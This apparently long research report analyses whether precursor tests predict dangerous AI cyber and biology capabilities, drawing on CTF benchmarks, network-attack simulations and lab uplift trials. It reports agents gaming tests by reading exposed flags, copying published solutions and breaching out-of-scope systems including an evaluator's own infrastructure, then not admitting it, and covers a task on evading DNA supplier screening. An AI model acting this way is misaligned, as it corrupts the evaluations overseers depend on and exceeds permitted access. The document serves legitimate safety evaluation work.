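The step a model does worst is a useful precursor only if the model has no way around it. Security engineers map the ways around a step with an *attack tree*, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and the means of reaching it on branches below. Schneier's *Attack Trees* uses the example of a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it's easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, but other branches list steps that are all required.

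A skill is necessary only if every route to the goal includes it, as in the example of the vault and the bribed guard. Suppose a model can reach a target either with skills P and Q together or with skill R alone. If it almost never manages P but manages R 60% of the time, it will reach the target about 60% of the time. A tester who chose P as the precursor will see an inversion, however often they repeat the tests. Failure at P therefore rules out the target only if there is no other route, and testers may not know every route. Schneier calls even the simple tree for the safe incomplete.

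### Shortcuts in the test and routes in the world

Some ways around a skill exist only because of how testers set up the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found a flag from the Cybench challenges in a configuration file, where it had been left by accident. Real victims' systems don't contain the answer in this way, so a model that submits such a flag has shown nothing about its hacking skill. If the task represents the target capability, the score exaggerates the danger, and testers may record a false inversion when the same model fails a sound precursor test. If the task is the precursor, the warning comes too early.

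Other ways of bypassing a skill work just as well on a real victim, as a burglar can cut a safe open without knowing the combination. When a model uses one of these, its high score on the target capability is accurate, and the precursor skill was unnecessary.

Whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on what testers want to know. In one of CAISI's tests, agents had to use a particular software flaw to cause an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models caused the effect without using the flaw. CAISI treats this as cheating and now tells agents that such attempts fail, which makes sense if the test is meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws. But a criminal trying to take a hospital's website offline wouldn't care which flaw was used, so a tester concerned about outages would count the same attempts as successes.

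### Where 1,056 flags came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover a flag without demonstrating an attack. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, with a limit of $3 per attempt. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

For each attempt, Milner and colleagues put the agent's actions and the system's responses in order and labelled every step with a phase of a standard security test, such as information gathering or exploitation. They could read from the record where the flag first appeared and when the agent submitted it. Deciding whether the agent had really attacked the target before then took judgement, so they had two AI models from different companies assess each attempt independently.

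A flag counted as a demonstrated exploit if the agent got it from the target through a real attack. When the agent got a flag from the target without one, it had usually read a flag that the challenge left exposed. Flags could also come from an outside source or appear only in the agent's written reasoning. People determined the origin of all 127 flags in that last group. Security researchers rejudged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts of no demonstrated exploit.

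| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target, then found the flag | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it where the challenge had left it exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags that rested on a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on another benchmark. The rest weren't all shortcuts, because the agents worked out 115 flags by reasoning alone, which is a valid way to solve a cipher, for example. If these count as legitimate, 16.2% of all the flags had no support. That figure ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31% on Cybench.

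Agents that took shortcuts reached the exploitation phase 42% of the time, compared with 89% for genuine solves. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since judges counted a solve as genuine only if the agent had attacked the target. The figure for genuine solves isn't 100% because judges could also accept an attack made during the earlier phase of analysing weaknesses. The reporting phase gives better evidence that the two groups behaved differently, because it played no part in the verdicts. Agents went on to that phase in 25% of shortcut solves but only 2% of genuine ones, and the pattern held in 16 of the 20 challenges that allowed a clear comparison.

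Testers can't easily find the shortcuts without reading the whole record. Milner and colleagues tried a simple keyword check on the command that revealed the flag, but it marked 28% of the genuine recoveries and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it couldn't tell the two apart.

Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on challenges from the training site Hack The Box, where the old ranking did not predict the new one. The size of the correction depended on the benchmark and hardly at all on the model, so the models probably changed places because their scores were close to begin with, not because some relied on shortcuts much more than others.

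The corrections matter more for ranking tasks. A challenge that leaves its flag exposed will have a high solve rate, so testers who build a difficulty ladder from past models' results will place it too low. They might then choose it as a precursor to a challenge that is no harder. Removing the faulty challenges would help only a little, because just five of them exposed the flag to all six models. Whether a challenge is a meaningful test can depend on the model. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, about a third had both supported and unsupported solutions from different models, even with credit for reasoning.

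An unsupported flag also doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. Milner and colleagues describe two such cases in detail, both involving a network failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, so it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to its target and found the organisers' published solution instead. Either model might have completed the intended attack if the network had worked, so a tester should treat these results as missing, not as a pass or a failure.

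### Rule-breaking in supervised tests

Models also try shortcuts on carefully built benchmarks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the task. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to try. AISI's staff read the records before publishing scores, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has affected a published result.

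Reading the record is more reliable than asking the model. The models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

In one case, AISI accidentally set a challenge that was impossible to solve, and the model tried a shortcut that was more worrying than the task. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system, which AISI thinks could have worked if the system had been less secure. A table of passes and failures would record only that the model failed the challenge, not that it attempted something much closer to the target capability.

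### Remembered solutions

Milner and colleagues found few flags that models had remembered, but a model can also remember how to solve a challenge. Players and organisers publish solutions to old challenges, and developers train models on large amounts of web text. If a model has learned a published solution and carries out its steps against the target, the record will look like a genuine solve.

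New challenges avoid this problem. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five online contests in 2025, before solutions were available. The agents shared one team account, but each saw only its own progress. The researchers' software passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents had little effect on the contests. With up to three attempts per challenge, the agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of 180 challenges reused from contests between 2017 and 2023.

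Lee and colleagues can't say how much of this gap is due to memory. A public rating of contests suggests that the old and new challenges were about equally hard, but the rating is crude. All three models they tested did 2.2 to 2.4 times as well on the old challenges as on the new ones, and ranked in the same order on both. We would expect this pattern if the old challenges were easier, or if all three models had memorised about the same amount.

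Web search had a clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues added it to one of their agents, the agent's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 more solves across three models and 180 challenges. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by using a published solution, so cheating could account for nearly all of the improvement. In one case, the agent installed a software package that gave it access to every flag in the benchmark.

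They also told an agent without web search to rely only on its own reasoning and not use anything it already knew about the challenge. Its success rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). They take this as a sign that a significant part of the original score came from remembered solutions. That's plausible, but a model may not be able to separate a remembered solution from general knowledge of security, and the instruction could have discouraged it from using either. The difference of 14 solves could also be partly luck.

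The low scores on live challenges are out of date, because the models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues ran with 17 new challenges, the best agent solved 12. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that the top team at a contest called Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three were a file so large that the organisers had to hand it out physically, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required players to persuade the organisers in person. Recall of published solutions can't explain success on new challenges, although knowledge of similar older challenges surely helps.

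Recall distorts the warning gap most when the precursor test is public and the target test is private. If testers use old public puzzles as the precursor and a new private simulation as the target, recall raises only the precursor score. The warning then comes before the model has the precursor skill, so the gap looks longer than it is. If the precursor is private and the target is public, recall could make the model appear to gain the target skill before the precursor skill.

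Remembering a method isn't always cheating, though, because real attackers also use known flaws. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attackers who broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 used a flaw that had been public for two months. A model that has only memorised how to exploit old flaws is still dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them.

### Software that supplies a missing skill

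A model can also do without a skill if software does that part of the work. Singer and colleagues built Incalmo, software that sits between a model and the network it is attacking. The model gives broad orders, such as to scan the network or copy data, and conventional programs carry them out. The researchers tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, counting a success if the system captured at least one important machine or set of data in five tries. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 when it had to write the commands itself.

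Models working without Incalmo had trouble choosing a sensible plan, and they also often got the details of a step wrong. Singer and colleagues tested ten models on a subset of ten networks, replacing the broad orders with 19 narrower actions. None of the models succeeded on any network, although each had succeeded on at least six with the broad orders. The models had evidently relied on the conventional programs to turn small actions into a completed step.

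A small model given that ability could beat a larger one without it. On a network based on the Equifax breach, Claude 3.5 Haiku with Incalmo took the data from all 25 databases, while Sonnet 4 without Incalmo got a single file. A tester who had tested the narrower actions as a precursor would have seen Haiku fail at them and might have concluded that it was no threat to a network. This is the best evidence that tools can make a precursor unnecessary. But the networks had no defenders and contained only known flaws, and current models may no longer need the help.

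Tools help much less when they don't supply the skill that the model lacks. In Tang and colleagues' contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 3 to 12 challenges depending on the agent program around it, while Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 1 to 3 whichever program it used. These programs mostly gave the model access to a computer and left the problem-solving to the model, whereas Incalmo took over much of the work that the model did badly. Sonnet did worse with two programs designed for hacking contests than with a general coding assistant, partly because those two programs restricted which tools it could use.

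Real attackers also rely on existing tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools instead of writing its own malware. The ability to write custom malware would therefore have been a poor precursor for this kind of operation. Anthropic's account doesn't show that Claude was unable to write such malware, so it isn't evidence of an inversion. Attackers have since used AI to build tools as well. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI-assisted system automatically rebuilt its tools when security products detected them.

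### Testing the model or the model with its tools

Testers have to decide whether to test a model alone or with everything an attacker could give it. Hacking contests faced a version of this question long before language models. Macaulay and colleagues say that players accepted automatic solvers because a person still had to find the weakness, pick the tool and interpret its output. They see AI agents as different because the agents automate that reasoning too. This is a good reason to restrict AI in a contest meant to develop human skill, but a tester who wants to know whether a system can break into a network has no reason to care which part of the system does the reasoning.

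The target capability is better measured by testing the model with its tools, because that combination is what would do the harm. AISI has left internet access on in hacking tests to match what a capable human attacker could use, but this means the agent may find the answer online. CAISI lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit only approved websites. It considers it legitimate to look up a number in a public database of factorisations during a cryptography challenge, but not to look up the challenge's solution.

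Rules can also be too strict. CAISI used to forbid agents from looking up any additional information about the flaw they had to exploit. It later decided to let them download the affected software's source code, since human researchers often do this. A model that failed under the old rule might have succeeded in a real attack.

A precursor should be tested with the same tools and elicitation effort as the target capability, but some precursors stop being useful once the model has those tools. If a program can solve a cryptography puzzle on its own, even a weak model will pass, and the test will trigger a warning years before the model can plan an attack. A good precursor for a model with tools is therefore something the tools can't do alone, such as deciding what to try next after an attack fails.

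Testing the model alone is still useful because it makes models easier to compare and helps testers tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better software around it. But failure in such a test is weak evidence of safety. Incalmo raised Sonnet 4's result from 3 networks to 37 without any change to the model, and anyone can use its published code. A developer that tests only new models could miss a jump like that, so it also needs to repeat the tests on existing models when the available tools improve.

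## From security knowledge to a complete network attack

Testers measure hacking ability at three levels. Written questions test a model's security knowledge, capture-the-flag challenges test whether it can use that knowledge against one target, and simulated networks test whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish. People find each level harder than the last, so a model's success at one level should be an early warning of success at the next.

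### Recognising an answer and producing one

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, studied the step from knowledge to isolated challenges. They used GPT-4 to extract about 2,000 pieces of technical knowledge from 1,084 solutions that players had published after hacking contests. They turned each piece into a multiple-choice question, then deleted the options to make an open-ended version. The two sets, together called CTFKnow, cover the same knowledge, but the open-ended set is stricter because an answer counted as correct only if it would work without changes.

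| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Five student players (on a sample) | 63.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o could evidently recognise many methods that it couldn't produce. If it had guessed among the four options whenever it couldn't produce the answer, it would have scored only about 63% on the multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice format also hid a difference between models. Llama 3 narrowly beat GPT-4 Turbo when given the options, but trailed it by 15 percentage points without them.

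Ji and colleagues then tested GPT-4 Turbo on 100 fairly easy capture-the-flag challenges. With a basic command line, it solved 39, and in another nine it identified the weakness but didn't recover the flag. It solved 59 with better tools, 61 when it could instead search a library of methods from published solutions, and 73 with both. On 200 harder challenges, their agent solved 9%, compared with 4% for an earlier agent.

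Part of the gap between knowing and doing therefore came from the set-up. In records from an earlier study, agents often failed because they lacked a software library and couldn't install it, which has little to do with knowledge of security. These results are now out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview has solved all of Cybench.

These scores also don't show by themselves that knowledge came first. The quiz and the challenges have no common scale, so 86% on one and 39% on the other could mean only that the quiz was easier. If the quiz questions were obscure enough, a model might solve the challenges before it passed the quiz. Establishing the order requires the dates at which models passed each test.

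### Four models with the same knowledge

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, tested newer models at all three levels. The knowledge scores below come from CyberMetric, a large multiple-choice test.

| Model | Knowledge | Cybench challenges | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% | No result |
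| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% | 60% |

The four models are within 2 percentage points of each other on knowledge, but the best solved three times as many Cybench challenges as the worst. A tester who had seen only the knowledge scores would have ranked GPT-5 last. Alias Robotics, which developed the benchmark, also makes alias0 and alias1, so its results for those two models need an outside check. The contrast between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B doesn't depend on those results.

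Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security doesn't imply being able to attack or defend a system. This is compatible with the ordering assumption, which requires only that the knowledge be necessary, not sufficient. Neither study found a model that hacks well but fails the quiz, which would be a counterexample to the assumption.

Their results do seem to reverse the expected order of the other two levels. All four models with results for both, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has no knowledge score, did better on the simulated networks than on Cybench. But there were only ten networks, none rated at the top difficulty level, while Cybench includes challenges meant for elite competitors. The researchers also used a different agent for each level. So a test isn't necessarily harder because it involves a network, and testers who want levels of increasing difficulty have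 to check how hard each one is.

### A ladder from beginner to expert

When AISI designed its hacking tests in 2023, graded questions were the usual method, but it went straight to practical challenges, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. It sorts the challenges into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. The lowest tier suits someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The apprentice tier suits someone with roughly one to three years of security experience, the practitioner tier three to ten, and the expert tier more than ten.

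Models have progressed through these tiers in the expected order. AISI reported in December 2025 that models were completing apprentice tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By then, basic tasks were no longer useful for comparing leading models, which had all solved every one since at least February 2026, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

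This is good evidence that human expertise predicts the order of broad groups of hacking tasks, but weaker evidence about any two tasks.

Ranking the same kind of tasks by human time seems to work less well for the longest ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a tight token limit, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit. Yet it failed more than a quarter of the time on expert-tier tasks. If both figures cover the same collection of tasks, the ones GPT-5.5 failed most often are not the ones that take people longest.

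AISI's estimate of the pace of progress also changed quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI doesn't offer these trends as predictions, but if a target capability were four doublings beyond its precursor, a tester extending the trends would have planned for a gap of 32 months using the November estimate and 19 months using the February one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

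### From single challenges to a whole network

AISI's 32-step simulation covers about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't include breaking in. There are no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says it did not explicitly train for hacking, became the first model to finish. It finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

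Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computing part of the network, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. This improvement came without a new model release. A tester using the first simulation as a precursor to the second would have had about a month's warning.

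GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert challenges, 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But it finished the 32-step attack in only 2 of 10 attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) also reports, while Mythos Preview finished it in 3. AISI's May figures are 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos checkpoint.

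Neither difference is large enough to interpret. The published expert scores are all multiples of 1/105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. In that case, GPT-5.5 led by three attempts out of 105. AISI's April and later figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than that lead. If two models each completed the full attack 25% of the time, their totals after ten attempts each would still differ about 79% of the time. Even the wider gap of 3 successes against 6 is weak evidence. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, a split at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time.

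The comparison wouldn't be an inversion even with thousands of attempts, because both models can do many expert challenges and finish the attack. At most, it would show that the model that is better at whole attacks isn't always better at isolated challenges.

Two open-weight models provide better evidence for that. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks in all four tiers. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the attack. Isolated challenges overstated how close both models were to taking over a network, so a warning based on those challenges would have come earlier than the models' developers might think. AISI treats the network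 results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Even if a model learns the steps before the whole attack, as the ordering assumption predicts, there may be little warning. Suppose the attack requires all 32 steps, the model gets one try at each, and each step has the same, independent chance of success. The chance of finishing the attack is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the power of 32.

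| Success on each step | Finishes a given attempt | Finishes at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 72% | Over 99% |

If the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it looks competent in single-step tests but has almost no chance of finishing the attack. At 95%, it will probably finish at least once in ten attempts, which may be all an attacker needs. The failure rate only has to halve twice to go from 80% to 95% success, and on a chart of single-step scores this looks like a modest improvement near the top of the scale.

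AISI's averages give a rough idea of how fast this can happen. If an attempt ends at the first failed step, an average of 16 completed steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. Between Opus 4.6, released in February, and Mythos Preview, announced in April, the failure rate per step would have halved, and the predicted chance of finishing would have risen from 22% to 46%.

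Those predictions are a little too high. With a 22% chance of finishing each attempt, Opus 4.6 would fail all ten about 9% of the time. With a 46% chance, Mythos Preview would finish three or fewer about 25% of the time. Either result could easily be luck, but together they suggest that some steps are harder than others. If most failures happen at a few difficult steps, a model can complete many steps on average but seldom finish.

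GLM-5.2's results also suggest this. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. If it lacked the skill, that step is the useful precursor. But if it couldn't keep the plan going, testing single steps wouldn't help, because the model could do each one in isolation and still fail the full attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes this second kind of failure as common. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix problems they caused themselves.

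Results from other benchmarks show how misleading an average over steps can be. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents had to find a flaw in software, demonstrate it and repair it. They completed the whole sequence in 7.6% of cases, but succeeded in 82.3% when they only had to make the repair. Finding the flaw was the main obstacle, so anyone using repairs as a precursor test would have been warned far too early. In another benchmark, which splits an attack into stages, agents scored an average of 0.41 out of 1 on the separate stages, while fully autonomous agents completed under 6% of whole attacks.

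Other departures from the assumptions help the attacker. An agent can retry failed steps, and it may find some steps already done. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. If half the 32 steps are already done, a model that is 95% reliable on each step finishes the rest about 44% of the time, compared with 19% for the whole attack.

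### How much warning each level gave

Models had security knowledge long before they could apply it in practice. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that beat the student players on multiple-choice questions dates from January 2024. That was about 15 months before any model completed one of AISI's expert tasks and 27 months before AISI reported the first complete network attack. The real lead may be longer, because an older model might have passed the same quiz. The dates are also rough because they come from different models and different tests.

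But a lead that long is of little practical use. A developer can't keep emergency precautions in place for two years because a model passed a quiz. By the time of CAIBench, every model passed the multiple-choice questions, so a pass no longer shows which models are close to the target. The open-ended questions test the same knowledge and would have stayed informative for longer, since GPT-4o still failed about half of them.

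A failure on a knowledge test could still mean something for a model whose developer has removed hacking material from its training. Even then, it wouldn't rule out the target capability. Ji and colleagues' agent solved more challenges when it could look methods up, and an attacker can give a model a library too. (The library may have included solutions to some of the challenges in their test, so the size of that gain is uncertain.)

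Isolated challenges gave a shorter warning, and its length depends on the pass mark. The first complete attack came about 12 months after the first success on an expert task. If testers had waited for a model to solve half of the expert tasks, the warning might have been only a couple of months. GPT-5.4 reached 52.4%, and AISI was already testing it alongside Mythos Preview in April 2026. A low pass mark is better here, even though it means more time on alert.

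None of these results shows an inversion, in which a model completes the full attack but does poorly on isolated challenges. This is limited reassurance, because only two models had finished the attack by May 2026, so only two could have shown an inversion. Both also scored near the top on isolated challenges, as did several models that couldn't finish the attack.

The isolated challenges are now becoming too easy, as the quiz did. When AISI removes its token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. RAND expects that simulated networks without defenders may soon be too easy as well. The 32-step attack was only a stand-in for the capability that matters most, attacking a well-defended system. AISI says it can't tell from these simulations whether Mythos Preview could do that, and it is building new ones with active monitoring and a response to intruders.

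Testers could get more warning from those simulations by counting completed steps from the beginning. In the round of results where Mythos Preview finished three attacks, Opus 4.6 finished none but completed an average of 16 steps, half the number in a full attack.

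## From biological knowledge to laboratory work

Testers can't watch anyone build a biological weapon, so they test parts of the work or harmless versions of it. These tests measure four different things, but people often discuss the results together as a model's "biology capabilities".

| What the test measures | Main example | Who takes it | When models reached expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of hazardous knowledge | WMDP | A model | No firm date, but by 2025 |
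| Troubleshooting judgment | Virology Capabilities Test | A model | April 2025 |
| Work on a computer | ABC-Bench | A model with tools | By May 2025 |
| Help at the laboratory bench | Active Site's trial | Novices using models | No expert comparison; no clear benefit in summer 2025 |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone make weapons, including biological ones. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Even a list of four allows 16 different answers, so guessing rarely works. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that experts with internet access scored only 22%. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists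 on questions from their own specialties.

### Agents working on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks. The models had to design pieces of DNA that would join into a given sequence, write code for a laboratory robot that joins the pieces, and get an order past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run. For comparison, biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks.

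| | DNA design | Robot code | Supplier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Lowest-scoring model | 70% | 51% | 39% |
| Highest-scoring model | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Number of models with a score | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues report that all the tested models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the supplier checks, this can only be true of four models, because three refused every attempt and another refused more than 90% of them. The averages leave out refused attempts. Three Claude models refused more than half of their DNA design attempts, so their scores on that task come from a minority of attempts.

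Refusals make it hard to use these results to study the order in which models acquire skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score on the robot code and refused the supplier checks completely. If a tester counted refusals as failures, as Zhang and colleagues did in one of their tests, this model would seem to lack an ability it may well have. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get much more help than a reader would expect from the score.

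The models did worst on the supplier checks. Liu and colleagues point out that the other two tasks draw on well-documented methods, while the supplier checks have no published method and require new reasoning. Of the four models with scores on both the supplier checks and the robot code, three did better on the code and one did equally well on both. The experts' scores would not have predicted this difference, because the experts found the two tasks about equally hard.

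"Above the median expert" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and Claude Sonnet 4's place at the 54th percentile on the supplier checks means it outscored seven of 13. The experts also had to write code for work that many of them would normally do by hand or with a design tool, and some lost marks for programming errors.

The paper dates from June 2026, but the oldest of its eight models, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025, about a month after o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test. The published dates therefore don't show whether models reached expert level at computer work before, after or at the same time as they reached it at troubleshooting.

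Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model wrote the code, and a person sent it photographs of the equipment and any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. The success rate was higher than in simulation, where the model didn't always check its own work. For at least this one step, a robot could do the handling that otherwise requires a person with steady hands and some practice.

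### Novices answering questions with AI

Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues measured it in 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 could program and worked on longer coding problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

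AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Novices with AI outscored the experts on this test and on two of the other three that had expert scores.

However, the models usually did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or rejected some correct ones. Someone who knew no biology could have scored higher by copying the best model's answers, so the study partly measures the models' knowledge again.

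AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it, a task AI does well. The comparison is weak because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

### Novices at the bench

A trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, measured something much closer to the capability that worries testers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety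 filters turned off.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The tasks used harmless materials and were modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

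The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This gives no sign that AI helped, though the difference is far too small to suggest that it made people less likely to succeed.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

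| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main measure, which counted only people who succeeded at every required task. About 14 people with AI produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. Without AI, about nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. With numbers this small, one or two people could change which group did better.

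The best evidence of uplift comes from growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of people with AI succeeded compared with 63% of those without it.

AI also seems to have helped people get further into tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has completed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. In a statistical model that accounted for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending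 on the task.

Pooling all five tasks gave an estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate drop in success to a large gain. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as rough.

The trial used many of the same models as Zhang and colleagues' study, but its results were very different. If AI had raised the odds of completing the core tasks by the same factor of 4.16, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished, instead of four. A novice can copy an answer to a written question, but has to carry out an experiment themselves, notice when it is failing and work out why.

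### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had made a prediction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people taken before the results were known: 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of core task completion | Internet only | With AI |
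|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

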